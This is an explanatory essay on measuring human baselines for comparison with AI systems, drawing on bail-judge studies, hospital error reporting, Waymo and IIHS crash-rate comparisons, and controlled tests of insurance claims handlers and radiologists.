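Some work may have no answer key to correct. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The test has 92 pairs of AI-written proposals, and the "right" answer for each pair is one researcher's preference. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched that preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

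Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so neither figure is an accuracy rate. The 77% is how often researchers shared a preference in clear cases only. Before any filtering, they agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Baig and colleagues had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept only judgments that a researcher was strongly confident in and that rated the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This was a reasonable way to build a test, but we can learn little from the human baseline about how people judge ordinary pairs of proposals.

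The recorded discussions help to explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had made an error by misreading the proposal. In 23% they had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment can show who was right. A claims office will find the same mixture. A reviewer who misses a receipt is wrong, but if two reviewers disagree about how generous to be with a loyal customer, the managers have to set a policy before anyone can count errors.

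### Outcomes that nobody sees

Another weakness of later outcomes, and an important one for human baselines, is that people's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. A bank learns whether someone would repay a loan only if it lends the money, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call such data selectively labelled in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

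As a result, some human mistakes never appear in the data. The court has a record when a judge releases someone who then disappears, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have come back. An AI that would have released that person gets no credit. Leaving out the unseen cases doesn't solve the problem, because judges may have jailed people for reasons not in the file, such as something they heard in the courtroom. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information makes evaluations misleading.

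Lakkaraju and colleagues compare an algorithm with judges without having to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. Their method, called contraction, uses differences in how many defendants judges release. It works where courts assign cases more or less at random, so that all judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. A stricter judge releases 700 of another 1,000, and 105 of those released miss their court date. The algorithm starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and jails the 200 it rates riskiest. That leaves 700 people free, the same number the stricter judge released. If only 70 of them missed court, the algorithm chose better than the stricter judge.

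*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also used the near-random assignment of cases to compare an algorithm with bail judges in New York City. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These findings help answer the objection that the judges may have cared about something the algorithm did not predict, such as violent crime or racial fairness.

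Contraction depends on having a lenient judge, and it cannot test an algorithm that would release more people than that judge did. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that some defendants may be ineligible for bail, so no judge releases them and their outcomes are never observed. The paper proposes learning from cases on which experts consistently agree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this approach as treating a case that several people all reject as one that would have turned out badly. That may be acceptable for training an algorithm, but it is circular for a human baseline because it assumes that people are right whenever they agree. A mistake shared by all the judges would never count against them.

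### What it takes to show that a judge is wrong

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) examines what one must assume before calling a judge's decisions mistaken. Without any assumptions, no one can call them mistaken, because the judge's good private information, or a stronger objection to jailing some kinds of people than others, could explain any pattern in the decisions.

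Two assumptions make it possible to detect a judge's mistakes. The first is that certain facts, such as a record of missed court dates, affect the judge's view of the risk but not how much the judge minds jailing the person. The second limits how jailed defendants could have behaved if released, based on comparisons between judges.

Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants who have similar records, and 9 of them miss court. We don't know how many of the other 10 would have, so between 9 and 19 of the 100 would have missed court if all had gone free. The stricter judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 50, of whom 5 miss court. Between 4 and 14 of the 50 she jailed would therefore have missed court, or 8% to 28%. Suppose she also released defendants of the same race with a different record, and 35% of them missed court. She then jailed a group with a lower risk of missing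 court than a group she released, and nothing she could have noticed in the courtroom would justify that.

By this test, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk between 2008 and 2013. The true share could be higher, because the test catches only mistakes that no private information could explain. The judges responded too little to the difference between defendants with clearly low-risk records and those with clearly high-risk records.

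Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm took over from the judges who made these mistakes. He scored the results by the share of released defendants who missed court and the share of all defendants in jail, assuming the worst about the outcomes nobody saw. Using the algorithm only for the clearly low-risk and high-risk defendants never made the results worse, and improved them by up to 20%. Using it for every defendant could make them up to 25% worse, depending on how he weighted the two shares. An AI can therefore beat people on the cases where they make predictable mistakes and still be a poor replacement overall.

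He criticises the earlier New York comparison for pooling all the judges. Pooling works only if the judges share preferences, apply them equally to all defendants and have equally good private information. His own method avoids these assumptions, but it still assumes that a defendant's record affects only the judge's view of the risk, which could be disputed. For instance, a judge might think that a person who has skipped court before deserves jail whatever the risk.

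More recent work still depends on assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible answers when judges know things the data leave out. To get a single answer, it must assume that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing, and that similar defendants could have been either released or detained. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions nobody can check.

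The claims office can investigate a random sample of the claims it refused, whereas a court cannot release a random sample of the people it considers dangerous. The office should also investigate a random sample of the claims it paid. The 200 claims it investigates to measure its senior staff's mistakes could provide both samples, as long as it picks them at random from all 1,000 and not only from those where somebody disagreed.

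## Estimating human error rates from records of everyday work

The claims office's staff get an estimated 2% of decisions wrong based on the complaints log, and 5.3% based on the corrected re-check. If every logged complaint concerns a real error, the log contains about 38% of the errors (2 / 5.3) and misses about 3,300 wrong decisions a year.

The 38% is uncertain. Another random sample of 1,000 claims could have given a corrected rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 7%, which would put the log's share of errors between 28% and 57%. If the handlers share all the senior staff's mistakes, so that the true rate is 11%, the log contains only 18% of errors.

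A log is still worth having because it covers every working day, costs little, and describes people doing their real jobs, which a test can only imitate. But anyone who wants to use it as a human baseline first has to estimate how much it leaves out.

### Why logs miss errors

An error enters a log only if someone notices it and then reports it. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, checked the records of 7,785 patients at two Australian children's hospitals and found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had noticed 580 of these (26%) and reported 25 (1.1%), or about one in 23 of those they noticed. The researchers also watched staff give medicines and saw 2,883 errors, 144 of which harmed a child, and nobody had reported any of them.

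The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) attributes the underreporting of errors to time pressure, fear of punishment and the lack of any perceived benefit. Claims handlers have the same reasons not to report their errors, and a handler who has misread a policy does not know there is anything to report.

A short error log can mean few errors or little reporting. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015) studied two Australian hospitals and found no relationship between the number of reports and the actual rate of errors, according to a summary by Macquarie University. Similarly, a manager who ranks two claims branches by complaints could reward the one whose customers have stopped complaining rather than the one that makes fewer errors.

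The errors in a log are also a skewed sample. In hospitals, voluntary reports tend to miss the more serious events, according to the review *Medication-related adverse events in health care*. Most unreported road crashes, by contrast, are minor. Scaling up a log can correct the total number of errors, but the proportions of minor and serious errors will still be wrong.

### Ways to find the missing errors

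Flynn and colleagues (2002) compared three methods of detecting medication errors on the same 2,556 doses in 36 American hospitals and nursing homes. A pharmacist confirmed 457 errors, and the researchers counted how many each method had found.

| Method | Errors found | Share of the 457 | Error rate it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching staff give the medicine | 300 | 66% | 11.7% |
| Reviewing patients' charts | 17 | 4% | 0.7% |
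| Reading incident reports | 1 | 0.2% | 0.04% |

The true human error rate was about 18%. A hospital that took its human baseline from incident reports would have rejected a dispensing machine that made one error in a thousand doses.

Direct observation came closest to the true error rate. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* describes the method: an observer follows the nurse, writes down each dose and later compares the notes with the prescriptions. It is expensive, and Flynn's observers still missed a third of the errors. *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients* also raises the problem that people may take more care when someone is watching. If they do, observation will underestimate their usual error rate.

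The observer also has to know what counts as an error. In a companion study of 36 facilities, which *Personalised, predictive and preventive medication process in hospitals* summarises, 605 of 3,216 doses (19%) were wrong. Of those errors, 43% were doses given at the wrong time. Excluding them lowers the human error rate to about 11%, so a machine that always gives doses on time would lose much of its advantage.

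The claims office used **random re-checks**, which are cheaper than observation and which staff cannot prepare for, but the reviewer sees only the file. Flynn's chart reviewers found so few errors because a chart shows what the nurse believed she had given. A claims file holds more of the evidence, but it won't contain a photograph the handler forgot to ask for.

**Planted test cases** are invented cases with known answers, mixed into the ordinary queue. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes show a weapon that isn't in the bag. If the claims office planted 200 such claims and the handlers got 12 wrong, their error rate on them would be 6%, with no dispute about the right answers. The risk is that the invented claims are tidier than real ones. The office should tell staff that it plants cases, but not which ones.

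**Insurance claims** include events that other records miss, because people who avoid the police may still want compensation. They also omit some events, such as damage that costs less to repair than the deductible.

**Two independent checks** can show how much both of them missed. Suppose two reviewers go through the same 1,000 claims separately, and the office confirms every error they find. One reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 36, and 27 are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 27 of the 40 errors already known from the first, or 67.5%. If she finds 67.5% of all errors, her 36 must come from a total of about 53. In general, if the two checks find *a* and *b* errors, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

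*N* = *ab* / *m*

The reviewers found 49 different errors between them, so they missed about four.

The formula assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. This is often false, and American crash data show how badly the estimate can go wrong as a result. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, reproduce a survey that asked households about their recent crashes. These are the results for damaged vehicles whose occupants were unhurt:

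| | Police knew | Police did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer knew** | 58.4% | 20.4% |
| **Insurer did not know** | 5.8% | 15.3% |

The police and insurance records alone would give an estimate of 5.8 × 20.4 / 58.4, or 2.0%, for the bottom-right cell. The survey estimate is 15.3%, more than seven times as much. Drivers who don't think a dent is worth reporting to the police often feel the same about the insurer. When two checks tend to miss the same errors, an estimate based on their overlap is a minimum, and the office should report it as one.

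### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Few jobs have better records than driving, and American police records still miss about a third of the crashes that injure someone. Waymo, whose driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, has to deal with this gap when it compares them with human drivers. For injury crashes, it calculates the human baseline, which it calls a benchmark, in four steps:

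1. It takes police reports from the areas where it operates and counts the passenger vehicles in crashes that injured anyone. It leaves out freeways, because the comparison covers only surface streets.
2. It divides that count by the miles people drove in passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road.
3. It weights the result by where its own cars drive. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in a city centre and twice in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo's cars do 70% of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 4.8.
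4. It divides by (1 − 0.32), because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.

The 32% of injury crashes that go unreported is a share of all injury crashes, so police records hold the other 68%. The total is therefore the recorded number divided by 0.68, which is 47% more than the recorded number. Adding 32% to the recorded number is an easy mistake, and would give the right total only if about 24% of crashes were unreported.

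Waymo's data on its own crashes come from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo counts every crash in which someone is reported or alleged to have been hurt, whoever was at fault. Through June 2026 its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human benchmark of 3.77.

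We can undo the correction to see how much of the result depends on it.

| Share of injury crashes assumed missing from police records | Human benchmark (per million miles) | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.56 | 74% |
| 32% | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

Waymo's cars do much better than the human benchmark in every row. The correction matters more for claims about how many crashes they prevented. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and about 330 of those come from the correction.

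Two other results on the same page need no correction. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent (0.29 per million miles against 1.61), and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent (0.01 against 0.21). Waymo did not adjust the airbag figure because nobody has estimated how many such crashes go unreported. Some probably do, so that comparison may slightly understate Waymo's lead.

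### Where the 32% comes from

The 32% comes from a report for NHTSA by Blincoe and colleagues, who estimate that 31.9% of injury crashes in 2019 went unreported, about 1.04 million out of 3.27 million. For crashes that only damaged property, they estimate 59.7%. Waymo's page gives this second figure as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and the 69.7% looks like a typo. It does not affect the injury benchmark, but using it to correct for unreported minor crashes would make the human rate a third too high.

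The estimates are also old. Blincoe and colleagues took their reporting rates from an earlier version of the report, which relied heavily on interviews with about 2,300 households in 2009 and 2010. The interviewers collected details only of the respondent's own injuries, so Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the unreported injuries by 1.51 to allow for other people in the car. A benchmark for 2026 therefore depends on people's memories of crashes, collected about 16 years earlier.

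Most unreported injuries are minor. According to the same report, 34% of minor injuries go unreported, compared with 6% of serious ones and none of the severe or critical ones. This supports Waymo's decision not to correct its serious-injury benchmark.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) collects studies from other countries that found very different shares. In Queensland, about two thirds of road injuries had no matching police record. A French study of 59,714 casualties found that police had recorded 37.7% of them. These studies count injured people instead of crashes, so their figures should not go directly into Waymo's formula. But they are a good reason not to apply the 32% to other countries, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between American cities too.

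### Reading 736 crash reports

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, removed the driverless-car crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 records that operators had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car, which left 736. They read the operator's account of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. At least two of the three researchers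 had to agree.

They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, so 22% were possibly reportable. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

Counting the uncertain cases as reportable raised Waymo's rate. With only the 25 definite cases, it would have been 88% below the human rate. The three readers could also have been too lenient and missed some reportable incidents. But about 203 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars would have to be reportable for its rate to equal the human one. The readers would then have missed more than two thirds of the reportable incidents, which is hard to believe.

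Teoh and colleagues checked their judgment against the operators' reports, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the incidents coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of those coded no. They take this as a sign that, if anything, they counted too many incidents. But 577 incidents were coded no, so these percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 incidents overall, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. Some officers may have stopped only because the car was a robotaxi. Either way, the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

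### Who supplied the data, and what each method assumes

| | Waymo | Insurance Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the comparison | The company that makes the cars | Researchers funded by insurers |
| Source of driverless crashes | Waymo's reports to NHTSA | The same reports, and other operators' |
| Source of driverless miles | Waymo | Waymo |
| Human drivers | Police records, weighted towards the streets Waymo uses | Police records for whole urban areas, unweighted |
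| Unreported crashes | Raises the human rate | Lowers the driverless rate |
| Main assumption | A national estimate of underreporting holds in these cities | Readers can tell from an operator's account what a person would have reported |
| Result | 82% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |

The close agreement between two methods with such different assumptions makes the result more convincing. However, the methods are less independent than they look, because both rely on Waymo for its mileage and its accounts of crashes. If Waymo overstated its miles, both studies would find it safer than it is, and outsiders have no other mileage figure to use. Waymo does publish its miles by location and the identifier of every crash it counts, so researchers can check the crashes against NHTSA's files.

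Other operators disclose even less. Teoh and colleagues found 50 possibly reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, which has since stopped running driverless taxis, but they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise's mileage was missing. A follow-up, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This doesn't require mileage data, but it cannot show which of them crashes more often.

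The choice of area makes a large difference to the estimated human crash rate. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for underreporting. Teoh and colleagues' human rate is 1.27, but their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. This probably explains much of the gap, and why the Institute found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35% lower than people's in San Francisco but 76% lower in Phoenix. Waymo's approach is better for estimating what would have happened if people had driven the same miles, though the Institute's is easier for an outsider to repeat.

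### What stays unmatched

Neither comparison accounts for time of day, because the public mileage data don't include it. People crash more at night, and Waymo's cars do a lot of night driving. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used purchased traffic data to fill the gap. They estimate that people driving in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average local driver. Against that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles.

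Matching the hour is fair if the question is who would otherwise be driving then. But the roads are more dangerous at 2 a.m. partly because more drivers are drunk or tired. Both comparisons include those drivers in the average, so they don't show how Waymo compares with the "careful and competent" driver of British law. Waymo says it cannot produce a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

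Blincoe and colleagues' national figures allow a rough calculation. Alcohol caused about 8% of non-fatal injuries in 2019, and about 29% came from crashes with a distracted driver. Removing both groups, ignoring any overlap, would cut Waymo's benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.4, and Waymo's cars would still have 72% fewer injury crashes. This calculation still counts the miles that drunk and distracted people drove, which makes the remaining drivers look safer than they are. But it also includes speeding and exhausted drivers, so it is only a guide to the size of the effect.

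Another difference is that some Waymo cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' possibly reportable crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not a car is occupied. The similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty seats explain only part of the result.

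### Comparisons that reach other answers

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, concluded from California's crash reports that robotaxis had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) both warn against comparing such reports directly with police records. California requires companies testing these cars to report damage of any amount, while drivers there generally have to report only injuries or damage above $1,000. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that many drivers don't report even those crashes because they fear higher insurance premiums.

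In the Institute's data, this difference is enough to reverse the result. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 driverless Waymo incidents, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower. The objection to Cummings's approach is therefore strong, but it does not prove that robotaxis have fewer minor bumps than people, because nobody has a good count of people's minor bumps.

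A mismatch of units can also make a fleet look worse. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet that is as safe as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

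Most of the faults in Tesla's published crash comparison make Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, look safer. The company has compared a figure for American drivers in general with the average distance its own cars travel between crashes when Autopilot is on. Autopilot needs constant supervision, so Tesla's figure measures a person and a machine together. People also use it mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer, while the national figure includes city streets. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) adds that national averages include older vehicles and use different definitions of a crash. When Tesla revised its past figures in January 2023, it said it had counted some crashes twice and included others too mild to meet its own threshold. Outsiders could not check this, because police records don't show whether Autopilot was on.

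A fair test of Autopilot would compare similar cars on similar roads with the system on and off, and count the same kinds of crash for both. The claims office needs an equally fair comparison if the seller of its AI offers a low error rate from another insurer, so the managers should ask whether that figure came from complaints or from a re-check, and which claims it covered.

The office should also re-check a fresh random sample every year, and investigate some of those claims fully so that it can update the correction as well, rather than skip the re-check and divide the new log by 0.38, much as Waymo divides by 0.68. If the rate in the log fell from 2% to 1.5%, dividing by 0.38 would give an error rate of 3.9%, and the staff would seem to have improved even if the only cause was that the office had moved its complaints form to a page that customers can't find. The log is more useful for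 showing which kinds of mistake make customers angry enough to write.

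## Testing people under controlled conditions

The re-check of past claims shows how the office's staff perform on ordinary days, but only one handler decided each claim, so the office can't tell whether a colleague would have decided it differently. Its records may hold few examples of an unusual kind of claim, and none for a product the insurer is about to launch. The handler may also have learned something by phone that wasn't recorded in the file, so the AI didn't have it. A controlled test fills these gaps because the office chooses the people, the cases and the conditions. Each of these choices can also raise or lower the human baseline.

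### Choosing the people and the cases

The office should list the handlers whose work the AI would take over and draw names from the list at random. Asking for volunteers is easier, but confident handlers are more likely to come forward, which makes the baseline too strong. Letting team leaders send whoever is free may make the baseline too weak, because they will probably send their newest staff. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise against using members of the research team, who know the purpose of the test and may have seen the answers.

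Each type of case should appear in the test as often as it does at work. Test designers often add extra rare cases because a random sample would contain too few to measure. For example, the insurer might expect 2% of claims on its new pet insurance to be fraudulent, but build a test in which half the claims are.

| | Frauds missed | Valid claims refused | Error rate in the test | Error rate at work |
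|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| AI | 10% | 9% | 9.5% | 9.0% |

In the test, the AI makes about half as many errors as the handlers, but it would make over 60% more at work, where nearly all claims are valid. The office can correct for the different mix of claims by measuring the two kinds of error separately and weighting them by how often each kind of claim occurs, as the last column does. This correction assumes handlers miss the same share of frauds whether fraud is common or rare, but people usually miss a larger share when it is rare.

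Cowley and colleagues also suggest leaving out cases so difficult or frustrating that people might stop trying. This makes sense for many psychology experiments, but the office has to decide its difficult claims too, and leaving out the ones handlers fail on would make the baseline too strong.

### Instructions, time and tools

The handlers and the AI need the same documents, policy wording and explanation of what counts as a good decision. If only the AI's instructions explain that refusing a valid claim is worse than paying an invalid one, the handlers will refuse more valid claims and the baseline will be too weak. If the handlers see photographs that the AI doesn't, the baseline will be too strong, unless the AI would also lack them after deployment.

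Time limits matter as much, and researchers seldom report them. Kang and colleagues found 49 reports on image-question tests that included a human baseline, but only one gave the time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. A handler who normally has 12 minutes for a claim will make more mistakes in five minutes and fewer in an hour, so the office should allow 12 minutes in the test.

The length of the session has a similar effect. Cowley and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary causes of fatigue unless fatigue is part of the study. Fatigue usually matters for a deployment decision, because the handlers get tired at work and this affects customers. A one-hour test on a quiet morning will make the baseline too strong. The office can avoid this by spreading the test claims over several ordinary shifts.

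The handlers should also have their usual tools, unlike physicians in studies that withhold their normal reference works. Giving the handlers better tools than their employer provides would make the baseline too strong.

### Pay, secrecy, a pilot and dropouts

People who have nothing at stake may hurry. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews how researchers pay participants in studies of people making decisions with AI. Most pay for performance, usually measured by accuracy, while others pay for finishing or add an element of luck. Researchers tend to set the size of the bonus by rule of thumb. One study paid $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts.

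A flat fee for finishing is likely to make the baseline too weak, and a large bonus can make it too strong if it makes people work harder than they do in their jobs. The office's own handlers need no bonus if they take the test during working hours on their normal salary. Outsiders do need one, but a bonus for overall accuracy would encourage them to stop looking for fraud, because someone who never suspected it would be right on 98% of the pet claims.

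The handlers should not know which of their answers the office will compare with the AI's, or they will take special care over those. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, hid test mammograms (breast X-rays) among a hospital's ordinary ones, with invented names and medical histories. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. They were told a case was a test only if they tried to file a final report of an abnormality. Markers should not know which answers came from the AI either, since a marker who hopes it will succeed or fail could mark it too generously or too harshly.

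A pilot with a few people shows whether the instructions make sense, the software works and the time limit is realistic. Without one, the office may count mistakes caused by a confusing form as errors in judging claims, which makes the baseline too weak. Handlers who take part in the pilot should not take the real test, because they have had practice.

The office should record everyone who drops out and why. Suppose 30 handlers start the test and 24 finish, with an average error rate of 7%. An AI with a 7% error rate would seem to match the staff. But if the six who dropped out would have got 12% wrong, the rate for all 30 is 8%, and the AI is slightly better. People who find a task hard or tedious are more likely to leave, so ignoring them usually makes the staff look more accurate than they are.

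Cowley and colleagues recommend attention checks, such as very easy questions, to find and remove careless participants recruited online. This is sensible when the online setting causes the carelessness. But removing the office's own handlers for carelessness would exclude a kind of error they may well make at their desks.

### Radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Even a careful test may misrepresent how people perform in their normal work. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms that each had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. The researchers compared the radiologists' original decisions to recall women for further tests with their decisions in the laboratory.

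On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035), and they differed less from one another (P < .01). A hospital that relied on the laboratory results would have set too low a human baseline and thought its radiologists less consistent than they were.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a tendency in the other direction. They took 200 mammograms that each of ten expert readers in New South Wales had reported on in the previous five years, and had the readers look at them again under one or two of three conditions:

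- in their own clinic, with the woman's earlier mammograms for comparison
- in a laboratory set up like the clinic, with the earlier mammograms
- in the same laboratory, without the earlier mammograms

Soh and colleagues measured agreement between the new readings and the original reports on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory when readers had the earlier mammograms, and 0.69 when they did not. Perfect agreement was unlikely because people don't always agree with themselves. When five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, their agreement was 0.77. So the test reproduced the group's normal decisions fairly well, though less well for some individuals.

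The readers' accuracy tended to be higher in the test. The change was statistically significant in four of the 15 comparisons for individual readers, and all four were improvements. Some of the improvement may come from how the cases were chosen. The researchers aimed to give each reader 20 cancers, ten of which that reader had missed in the clinic. A reader who originally found only half the cancers because of this selection would probably find more of them the second time under any conditions. The five other experts found a median of 70% of the cancers in a set built this way.

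Soh and colleagues also suggest that Gur's radiologists did worse in the laboratory because they lacked the software that marked suspicious areas for them in the clinic. If so, the "laboratory effect" is partly the common mistake of testing people without their tools. Radiologists may also try harder when a real patient depends on them. Nobody can assume that a test overstates or understates people's performance without checking how it differs from their work.

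### People miss more when the target is rare

One difference, how often the target appears, has a more predictable effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials. They missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%.

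Evans and colleagues tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Adding them this slowly raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
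|---|---|---|
| Hidden in normal work (about 1% cancer) | 30% | 20% |
| Test session (50% cancer) | 12% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in normal work, so those cancers were visible to a reader who expected to find them.

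If these rates held for all of a clinic's patients, about 30 in 10,000 women would have cancer. Radiologists would miss about four of those cancers at their test-session rate, but nine in normal work. An AI that missed six would look worse than the radiologists did in the test, but it would miss fewer cancers than they do in the clinic. The hospital would also have to compare false alarms before choosing it.

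Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in more than the number of cancers. They argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because people should try harder when the patients seem real than in an obvious experiment. That isn't certain, since people may also concentrate harder when they know researchers are checking every answer. But the pattern matches the laboratory experiments, in which only the frequency of the target changed.

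Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People become more reluctant to say that a target is present, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other things does not reliably decline. The shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the biggest shifts, a sign that studies with weaker results may have gone unpublished.

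Telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift larger, perhaps because it kept reminding them how rare the targets were. A test should therefore give feedback only as often as the job does. Claims handlers seldom find out whether they were right, so the office should not tell them after each test claim.

Weighting the results is therefore not enough for the pet insurance test. Handlers who see fraud in every second claim will suspect it more readily than they would in their normal work, so the test will overstate both how much fraud they catch and how many honest customers they refuse. An AI that applies a fixed threshold to each claim separately will not be affected by the higher fraud rate. If the insurer needs more frauds than a random sample contains, it can add them gradually among ordinary claims, as Evans and colleagues did.

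### Usual work and best work

In 1988 the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli distinguished typical performance, what workers do day to day, from maximum performance, what they can do when they try their hardest. They compared the speed and accuracy of supermarket cashiers on ordinary shifts, which the stores' checkout systems recorded, with the same cashiers' results in a short test. The correlations were low, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on the job.

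By their definition, performance is typical when people do not know they are being evaluated, have not been told to do their best, and are measured over a long period. It is maximum when people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to try hard, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Most human baseline studies measure maximum performance, while a random re-check of old claims measures typical performance.

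Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, measured the difference. They asked students to spend an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer products on two retailers' websites. The students worked alone, on computers with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in and watched for five minutes. If asked, the experimenter said it was just a check on how things were going.

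| | Alone, before | Watched | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |

The students were between 24% and 34% faster when someone was watching. An AI that found 0.8 correct prices a minute would be slower than the watched students but faster than the same students working alone. The students did not search more cleverly when watched, so the gain seems to have come from effort. Klehe and Anderson reported that, of 150 students, eight left early because they found the work too strenuous or too boring, and technical faults spoiled the data of four more. Without those eight, even the results for students working alone are probably a little too high.

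The test also changed how the students ranked. Their speeds in the two unwatched periods had a correlation of 0.73, but their watched speed had a correlation of only 0.65 with their unwatched speed before the visit and 0.49 with their unwatched speed after it. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, pooled research on many kinds of jobs and put the correlation between the two at 0.42. If that held in the claims office, handlers who scored one standard deviation above average in a test would average only 0.42 standard deviations above the mean in daily work. The managers should not use a test to decide which handlers do the best daily work.

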